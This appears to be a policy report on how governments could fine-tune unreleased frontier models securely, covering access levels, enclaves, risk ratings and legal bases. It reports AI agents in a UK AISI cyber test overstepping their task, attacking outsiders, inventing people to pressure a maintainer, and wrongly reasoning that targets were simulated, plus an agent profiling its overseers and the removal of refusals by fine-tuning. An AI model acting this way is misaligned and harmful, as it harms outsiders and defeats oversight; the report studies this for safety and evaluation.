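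The companies have written much of the public record themselves. For details of the 2025 safeguard tests, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a similar NIST statement refer readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic published UK AISI's findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its own document. The governments endorsed these accounts, which makes outright inaccuracy unlikely, but a company has a reason to publicise flaws it has fixed and say less about those it has not. The posts also do not reveal how many weaknesses remained unfixed or whether a company refused any request for access.

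Governments also leave things out. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models behind its results, so readers cannot tell which company's safeguards took ten minutes to defeat and which took seven hours. There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy.

Other researchers can seldom repeat the tests. They would need the same pre-release version, which may differ from the released model, and often the same private tasks and attack prompts. OpenAI's special configurations for UK AISI existed only for that project. The 2024 reports are the easiest to check, because US AISI used several public sets of questions and challenges and described its changes to them. Even for those reports, outsiders could repeat the method only on the released model.

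A company or government that fine-tuned an unreleased model and found that it could help make a biological weapon would have strong reasons to keep the result secret. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that CAISI has never run such a test, especially since its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The evidence about UK AISI is better, because the institute has said that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests.

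## How controlled fine-tuning access can be arranged

A company that lets a government fine-tune an unreleased model needs to protect the weights, which are among its most valuable property. The government, in turn, may have training data that is too dangerous or too secret to show the company's staff. Researchers have proposed several arrangements. Companies could offer the simplest with their existing systems, but the most protective have so far been tested only with prompting, not fine-tuning.

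### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompting, including a helpful-only version, earlier saved versions, the model's written reasoning and filters the tester can switch off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, output probabilities, filter responses and control over how the model picks each token | The model's internal activity, fine-tuning with a custom training objective and direct access to the filters |
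| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Settings used when the model runs, its connections to tools and data, and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and safety training data |
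| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They match the levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice. UK AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, which would not meet even level 1.

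The output probabilities in level 2 make small changes easier to measure. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 40% of the time. Estimating that rate from 100 sampled answers would give a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, while the probabilities give the rate in one query. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this reduces the computation needed for a statistically sound test. Using probabilities works best for short answers, because a model that reasons at length may reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning.

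The custom objective in level 3 lets the tester change what the training aims for. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning rewards only imitation of the supplied answers, which can damage a model's other abilities. In the sandbagging game, for instance, training against refusals lowered most scores. A tester who can write the objective could add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

L_custom(θ) = L(θ) + β · E[KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)]

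Here L(θ) is the usual supervised objective, π₀ is the original model, and β is the weight of the penalty on KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions on ordinary text.

Charnock and colleagues write that level 2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies today. They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that companies could manage the remaining risk with APIs, secure enclaves and non-disclosure agreements. This is convincing as a claim about engineering, because most of the parts already exist. OpenAI has offered supervised fine-tuning and output probabilities, and Anthropic has shown governments its filters' scores. But offering commercial fine-tuning with content checks on is a weak precedent for turning those checks off on an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that testers who can fine-tune a model and study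 its filters learn things that would help an attacker.

Charnock and colleagues caution that they worked from public information, so their levels may not match what companies really provide.

### Four arrangements compared

The three levels do not specify where the training happens or who runs it. A company could give the government a private fine-tuning API, have its own staff run the government's training jobs, invite the testers onto its premises, or use a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's operator.

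| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the training data | What the tester can measure | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private API | The company | The company, unless it keeps a promise not to look | Scores before and after training, and output probabilities if the company supplies them | Adapting an existing service, plus computing for each job |
| Company staff run the jobs | The company | The staff who run them | Whatever the company agrees to run, partly at second hand | Skilled staff time for every run |
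| Company premises | The company | The company, if the data go onto its machines | Potentially everything in level 3 | Travel, vetting, supervision and secure equipment |
| Secure enclave | The company, with an encrypted copy inside the enclave | Only the government, if the hardware and software work as intended | In principle, anything both sides approve | Engineering, legal agreements and code review |

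A private API is the easiest option to set up because it is the company's existing service with the content checks turned off and access limited to a short list of users. It would need to offer finer controls than some customers get, such as those the testers in the sandbagging game relied on.

The main weakness of fine-tuning through a company's API is that the company's servers handle the government's data in readable form. Some companies promise certain customers that they will not keep data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, faced the same problem when they tested OpenAI's o3, so they used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's API.

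If company staff run the fine-tuning jobs, the government gets help from the people who know the model best. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after an early outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. But this arrangement makes the testing less independent. A company that would prefer a low score has little reason to keep trying new learning rates after the first few fail, and the government may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a lack of effort in training it. The testers can reduce this problem by choosing the settings themselves and asking for the loss recorded at each step. They can also keep their test questions private by running them on the finished model through an API, but the staff will still see the training examples.

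Software can formalise this arrangement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow in which an outside researcher proposes questions remotely through PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined. Bucknall and colleagues object that an earlier proposal of this kind protected only the model's owner, because the owner had to read and approve all the audit code.

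Working on company premises suits tests that require access to the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies either bring auditors on site under controlled conditions or issue them monitored devices. Charnock and colleagues add escorts, personnel screening and rooms for reading documents, all of which other industries already use. They don't estimate the cost, but they warn that few company staff may have both the time and the experience to run such safeguards. A test of 20 business days would occupy a supervisor for about a month.

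The company could instead send a copy of the model to a government facility. This would protect the training data completely but put the weights at much greater risk. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted weights of a leading model so that it could keep its test secret.

### One controlled job, step by step

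*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed list of security controls. The three wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The paper leaves government evaluators out of its scope, but most of the controls would apply to them too, for example if a government institute wanted to train an unreleased model on 200 worked answers in virology through a private API.

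Controlled fine-tuning access starts with a written agreement that names the model, the purpose, the dates and the people who will see the results. Hurel and colleagues also propose that the company vet the testers and assess the institute's security, and that both sides agree how many hours the testers have to report a dangerous ability. A single contact at the company can then handle requests, so the testers do not lose days looking for the right engineer.

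Each tester gets a named account with a hardware security key, because shared passwords would make it impossible to tell later who had done what. The account gives access only to the tools needed for this job and expires on a preset date.

The institute encrypts the 200 answers and uploads them, and the company gives it an identifier for the exact version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary code, which would let testers check that two results came from the same version without revealing anything about how the company built the model. The institute needs the identifier to know whether the version it fine-tuned is the one the company later sells.

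The company switches off its content checks for this job and trains the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from its other systems. It must never put the altered model on a server that customers use. The institute should ask for several runs with different random seeds and for copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Testing happens in the same closed environment. The model may now answer any question about viruses, so it should have no open internet connection. If a test requires a search tool, the testers can give the model a stored collection of pages to search instead. The model's answers may be as hazardous as the training data, and Hurel and colleagues expect evaluators to have rules for storing, sending and discarding them.

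The company keeps a log throughout. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing sessions, and looking for patterns of queries that could help someone copy the model. But a full log would also contain the institute's questions and the model's answers, which could expose government secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to record account names, times, job sizes and the amount of data leaving the system, but not the text.

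When the agreed period ends, the accounts close automatically. Someone then uses a checklist to find forgotten accounts and access keys that still work.

Finally, the company deletes the uploaded file, the altered model, its adapters, the saved copies and any backups. Deleting the file alone would not be enough, because a model can retain parts of its training data. Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered training data from GPT-2. But if the company deletes everything on the last day and later disputes the result, nobody can test the altered model again. The company and the institute could keep an encrypted copy of it until they have settled the report, or the institute could keep its data and settings and repeat the training on the same model version.

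Hurel and colleagues make the company responsible for the technical controls, such as the sandbox and automatic expiry. They assign nearly all the procedures and all the contract terms to both sides. A government institute would therefore share responsibility for security, even though the weights never leave the company's servers.

### When each side has something to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between the company's secrets and the evaluator's as a mutual privacy problem. In the case of a company C and a government G, let P_C be the information that the company wants to keep from the government, and R_G the information that the government needs from the company. P_G and R_C are the same two sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

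P_C ∩ R_G ≠ ∅ and P_G ∩ R_C ≠ ∅

The government and the AI developer each need information that the other wants to hide. "Information" here includes access to models and data, and assurances such as proof that the testers are staying within agreed limits.

When testers only prompt a model, the company has little direct need to read their questions. It mainly wants assurance about the testers' conduct, although checking on them could reveal the questions anyway. Fine-tuning makes this problem harder because the training file contains answers as well as questions. The best file for testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon might be a set of correct instructions for building one. Anthropic values government testers for their expertise, including in intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and training examples based on that work could well be classified. The company's engineers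 may then not be allowed to read the examples, and the government has no right to the model's weights.

Governments also have a more ordinary reason to keep their tests secret, since a company could train its model to pass a test it has seen. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's software, to cheat on an official emissions test, had to recognise the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and it controls the model throughout.

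The most practical way to handle classified examples today is probably to use a small group of company engineers with security clearances. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement from company mergers, the "clean team", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict of interest. Cleared engineers could run the government's jobs on a closed network and take no part in training the company's next model. The government would still have to trust employees of the company it was testing, but only a few, and it would know who they were.

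A government could also avoid the problem by training on less sensitive material, such as published virology, but this can miss a narrowly hidden skill, as Oak showed in the sandbagging game.

Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Its staff would also need clearances to handle classified data. Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace trust in the intermediary. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but so far, work on using them for private audits has protected only the company's model. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would prove an API's operator was not recording an evaluator's queries.

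One objection to this secrecy is that outsiders can't check the quality of a test they can't see. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and being more open where the subject is less sensitive. For fine-tuning, a government could publish the number of examples, the amount of computing and the comparison models it used, while keeping the examples secret.

### How a secure enclave works

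Of the four arrangements, only secure enclaves are designed to hide each side's material from the other. In the mechanism Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that outsiders can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

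Before sending anything, each party asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software running inside it. The company sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted test only if the fingerprint matches the software they have agreed on. The cloud provider could still defeat the protection by colluding with the chip's manufacturer, and so could anyone who exploited a flaw in the approved software.

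The code that runs the model and the evaluator's scoring methods may both be trade secrets, so each side can redact parts of its code. A checking program confirms that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small early trial that OpenMined, Anthropic and staff from UK AISI ran in 2024 in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and the institute approved the code, and the enclave ran it on GPT-2 and the five rows, then shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds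 with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The evaluator could not see the model's weights but could see its architecture, which would be a problem with a commercial model.

The first trial with real secrets came two years later. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, tested it with prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see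 the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the attestation. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also could not rebuild some of the system software to check that it was what Google said it was.

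Enclaves can also fail through ordinary mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of Meta's enclave system for processing private messages. The review found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. It caught these flaws in time, but their presence suggests that a government should have its own experts examine an enclave before loading classified data into it.

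### From testing to training in an enclave

Neither trial involved fine-tuning. Training in an enclave should be possible in principle, since it is another computation that both sides can approve, but it needs much more memory than running a model. Running a model typically takes about 2 bytes per weight, whereas full fine-tuning with the widely used Adam method takes about 16, before counting temporary working data. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold a model of up to about 40 billion weights for testing, but could fully fine-tune one of only about 5 billion. Training a small adapter needs far less memory because the original weights stay fixed.

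A model with a trillion weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes, filling 25 such chips before any training began. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many chips. According to the 2024 trial's report, larger clusters bring a new weakness, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of the model.

If the engineering works, an enclave would solve the problem of disposing of the altered model after testing. The model would exist only in encrypted memory and become unreadable when the chip destroyed the key. The testers would have to finish their questions before then, or save an encrypted copy under terms both sides accepted. Whoever sets up the enclave pays for it and can switch it off, so a government might prefer to be the host in case the company decided to stop a long run partway through.

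The company would also need to be sure that testers could not carry the weights out in their results. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that lets auditors record and adjust a model's internal activity while restricting and monitoring the data they export. A cap on the volume of exports would remove much of this risk without anyone reading the model's answers. Ten thousand answers of a thousand words each take up roughly 60 megabytes, far less than the 2,000 gigabytes in a trillion-weight model.

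Trask, Messing and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing cost of encryption at less than 5%, although training across many chips might cost more. They found that the bottleneck was the work of lawyers, who had to draw up agreements, and engineers, who had to review each other's code. Developing the software is also expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

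ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that the US government's CAISI has signed a research agreement to use OpenMined's software, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. A useful next trial would train a small adapter on a modest commercial model, using harmless examples that the company cannot see. This would fit on a single chip and test the step that both earlier trials left out.

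## Security risks: expert assessments and a reported incident

Fine-tuning access lets an outsider make a company's model more dangerous, at least in a private copy. In their RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues compared the security risks of fine-tuning access with those of other kinds of access. They drew mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 with people from AI companies, evaluation groups, government, civil society and cyber security.

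### How the experts rated each kind of access

The main result is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means the access is one of the main ways to carry out an attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker considerably, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings for three types of access.

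| Risk | Prompting the model | Reading its internals | Altering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild it | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing of safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
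| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that the ability to alter a model is the riskiest form of access overall, but not for every type of risk. Someone who can read a model's internals may be able to copy the weights, so that access poses a greater theft risk than fine-tuning. They rated prompting alone as a high risk for bypassing safeguards, since a jailbreak requires only prompts.

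The matrix also gives one set of ratings to everything from fine-tuning through a service to editing the weights directly. Some of these ratings look too severe for a government tester who uploads a file and never handles the weights.

### What the ratings mean for a fine-tuning job

Manipulation means changing a model so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. An attacker might remove its safety training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hurel and colleagues stress that such changes last and affect everyone who later uses the model. In a government fine-tuning job, however, only the testers use the altered model. The company saves it as a separate copy or as an adapter and leaves the public model unchanged.

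The change would reach the public only if something else went wrong. The company might put the wrong version on a public server, or let the testers' file or the altered model's answers into the training data for its next model. Even a small amount of this data could matter, because work by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

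Testers are often asked to bypass safeguards, so the danger is that others could learn from their work. If testers discover that fine-tuning on forty innocent-looking examples removes a model's refusals, anyone who learns the method and steals the weights could do the same. The method might also work on the company's public fine-tuning service, if it has one.

Weaponisation means using a model to do real harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks. A model that has learned from expert answers and no longer refuses requests would be more useful for this than the public version. But only approved accounts can use it, so anyone misusing it would have to be a tester or someone using a tester's account.

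An account left open too long is also a greater risk if it allows fine-tuning. A former tester could use it to train new altered models, not just to send more prompts, after everyone had stopped monitoring the project.

The medium rating for theft may be too high for testers who use an API, because they never receive the weights. They could still train another model on the model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way. Fine-tuning would probably help someone copying a model only a little, by removing refusals that got in the way.

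The best-known accidental exposure of a model happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers using a fine-tuning service don't receive the weights and so can't leak them, though they could still leak the training file or the altered model's answers.

Stolen credentials are a risk with every kind of access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. If that access had included unfiltered fine-tuning, the intruders could have trained the model on any data they chose.

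### How much weight the ratings can bear

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. AI companies disclose few incidents, so the experts had little evidence to draw on. The evidence cited for the dangers of altering a model comes mostly from experiments in which researchers removed safety training from open-weight models or built backdoors into their own models. It also includes WormGPT, a criminal tool whose creator fine-tuned an open-source model on data about malware. None of these cases involves an evaluator who abused fine-tuning access to a closed model.

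A high rating reflects how much the access would help an attacker. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, because it does not account for how many evaluators would attack or how many thieves would target them.

Google supported the study. It is also one of the companies that would have to grant the access, and these companies have an interest in emphasising the risks of letting outsiders in. There is little sign that this interest shaped the conclusions. Hurel and colleagues argue for shared rules that would make deeper access easier to grant, and they say their views are not necessarily Google's.

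The study excludes government regulators and law enforcement, which is its most important limitation here. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also treats government access as different from access by independent evaluators or security researchers. The ratings therefore need some adjustment before anyone applies them to UK AISI or CAISI.

### When the tester is a government

Some risks should be lower when a government institute does the testing. Hurel and colleagues list competitors among the most likely thieves of models, and a government institute does not sell a competing model. It can also use security-cleared staff and established rules for handling secret material, which should make insider leaks less likely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the new institute might develop.

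Espionage by other states is a bigger worry. An institute that tests models from several companies collects material about all of them, so a break-in there could expose more than a break-in at any single private evaluator. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary reviews under the executive order of June 2026 could attract malicious actors by concentrating sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats in federal systems.

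Fine-tuning would add to the sensitive material the institute holds, which might then include expert answers about weapons, transcripts from models that no longer refuse, and notes on which training data worked best against each company's safeguards. If the institute worked through a private API, it would still not hold the weights, so a thief would get this material but not the models.

Leaving everything with the companies would not solve the problem either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates their security at roughly the third level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level should disrupt criminal gangs and malicious insiders, but not a state with greater resources.

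The model under test could also collect information about the institute. In April 2026, UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An institute should therefore keep its files on one company's model separate from any environment where another company's model is running.

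A government may also want to use an altered model itself. The June 2026 order told US agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. A company that helped an agency train its model to hack as well as possible for a test might reasonably ask what would happen to the model afterwards. Under a private API, the company can at least delete it. Hurel and colleagues define weaponisation as something an adversary does, so their matrix does not cover use by the government itself.

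### Controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues match each of their controls to a risk. These are the ones that matter most for fine-tuning:

| Control | Risk it addresses | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Bypassing of safeguards | Company |
| Hardware security keys and minimal permissions | Stolen credentials | Company |
| Credentials that expire automatically | Access that outlasts its purpose | Company |
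| Exit checklists and regular checks of who has access | Access that outlasts its purpose | Both |
| Logging and review of sessions | Theft | Both |
| Destruction of data | Theft | Both |
| Prompt notice of security incidents | Accidental exposure and stolen credentials | Both |

Shared responsibility works only if the agreement assigns specific tasks to each side. The company keeps the logs, but the institute is better placed to notice that a tester's account was active while the tester was on holiday. Both sides also hold data they must delete, and if the contract requires only that "the parties" destroy it, each may assume that the other has done so.

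Some of these controls also serve purposes that the table does not show. Isolation, for example, makes an altered model less likely to reach customers. This helps with manipulation, for which the study lists no controls even though altering a model gets a high rating for that risk. A company could fill part of the gap by comparing digital fingerprints of the public model's weights from before and after the job to confirm that the weights have not changed. It could also bar the testers' file and the altered model's answers from all future training.

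The list also has little on risks from the model itself. Hurel and colleagues concentrated on what people do with their access, whether on purpose or by mistake, though they recognised that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Two months after they published the study, UK AISI had an incident of that kind.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test took harmful actions against real people and organisations without being asked to. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

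UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task, and staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among 43 runs with the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

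In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

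UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the companies' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

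Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Nobody was monitoring the test live either. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

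UK AISI reports switching off filters, not retraining the models, and does not list fine-tuning as a cause. The incident therefore does not appear to be a case of testers losing control of a model after training away its restraint.

Private evaluators had similar problems. OpenAI says that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reported an incident involving OpenAI's models on 29 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases suggest that the problem lay in how evaluators generally ran hacking tests, rather than in anything specific to a government.

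### The pause and the changes of 1 October

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most testing.

It said it had now made the three changes it had promised. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task while a test is running. It also reconsidered how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

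The pause shows that weak security can deprive a government of evidence as well as expose it to harm. For about two months, Britain's main testing body could not run its most dangerous cyber tests, while companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

### What this implies for models without safeguards

The models in the incident still had whatever restraint they had learned in training, but it did not prevent the incident. A model that a government has fine-tuned to stop refusing may have even less restraint. UK AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This is even more important when testers have deliberately changed the model's behaviour.

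Removing refusals would not necessarily make a model more likely to attack strangers. Training could weaken a model's tendency to decline questions about nerve agents without much affecting its tendency to stay within the limits of a task. A government could test this by giving the original and altered models the same tasks on a simulated network with no outside connection, then comparing how often each exceeded its instructions.

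*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used simulations of this kind to study the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Newer models have not necessarily improved. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

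These results make a model's written reasoning a weak basis for live monitoring. A monitor could let a real attack through because the model wrote "this is only a simulation." Blocking the action itself is safer, for example by refusing connections to any address that staff have not approved. Fine-tuning can also disrupt how a model reasons, which could make its written reasoning even less reliable.

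Controlled fine-tuning also requires isolating both the company's systems and the government's. Hurel and colleagues' isolated environment protects the company's systems while the company trains the model. When the altered model works as an agent, it may run on the company's servers while its commands run on the government's machines. UK AISI's agents got out onto the internet from the government's side. The government therefore has to secure its machines, and both sides should be able to shut the model off immediately.

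Much of the risk depends on which tools the model has during the test. A model that only answers written questions about virology cannot contact anyone, even if testers have removed all its refusals. A government could begin with tests like these and add tools one at a time, leaving internet access until last. But a real attacker would have the internet from the start, so a test without it may underestimate what the model could do.

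## The agreements and laws that give governments access

Even with security in place, a government can fine-tune a closed model only if the company agrees or the law requires the company to allow it. American and British testers depend on the company's agreement. The European Commission has a legal power that probably covers fine-tuning, but it comes with conditions and suits models already on sale better than unreleased ones.

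| Body | Basis for access | Could it obtain fine-tuning access? | Could it insist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Agreements with five companies | If the company agrees | Apparently not |
| US National Security Agency and other agencies | Executive Order 14409 and an unpublished framework | If the company agrees | No |
| UK AISI | Companies' cooperation | If the company agrees | No |
| European Commission | Article 92 of the EU AI Act | Probably, for a model on the EU market | Probably, if the conditions are met |
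| Outside evaluators that a company appoints | EU Code of Practice | If the company considers it "appropriate" | No |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements promise access to major new models, but a company could meet that promise by letting government staff send prompts, so CAISI is not entitled to train the models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for publishing results.

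In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as reflecting "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what each side intends to do, and courts usually cannot enforce it. Unless these MOUs are unusual, CAISI has no legal remedy if a company refuses a request.

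The agreements cover "targeted research" as well as evaluations, and fine-tuning could fall under either. Neither CAISI nor the companies appear to have published the texts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them mentions fine-tuning. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, so a company that agreed to fine-tuning would want to settle which agencies could use the altered model.

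General wording in an agreement would probably not settle a dispute over access. Charnock and colleagues cite the evaluation standard AEF-1, which requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. A company could argue that prompting a helpful-only model is sufficient, and the institute could disagree. To give CAISI a firm claim, an agreement would have to name unfiltered fine-tuning, identify the model version, and specify how many training jobs the institute could run and for how long.

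### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities.

The review starts with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

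Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so the full window would just meet the EU Code's figure of 20 business days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, or about 64 working days. Trump declined to sign that draft, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the length of the window was the only substantive difference between the two versions. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the review voluntary, while others wanted it mandatory. In CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, industry sources said that many AI companies preferred a shorter review because models develop quickly.

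The lost 60 days matter more for fine-tuning than for prompting, because an agency can write its questions before a model arrives but needs the model to find out which training examples and settings work.

The order does not define "access" or mention fine-tuning, weights or the removal of safeguards. It makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use", and a company could cite the "use" requirements to object to the government training its model. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It does not create a duty to let the government test a model, though such a duty would not necessarily be a licensing requirement.

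The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens but mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the order's definition, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in the new reviews because CAISI has much of the government's technical expertise.

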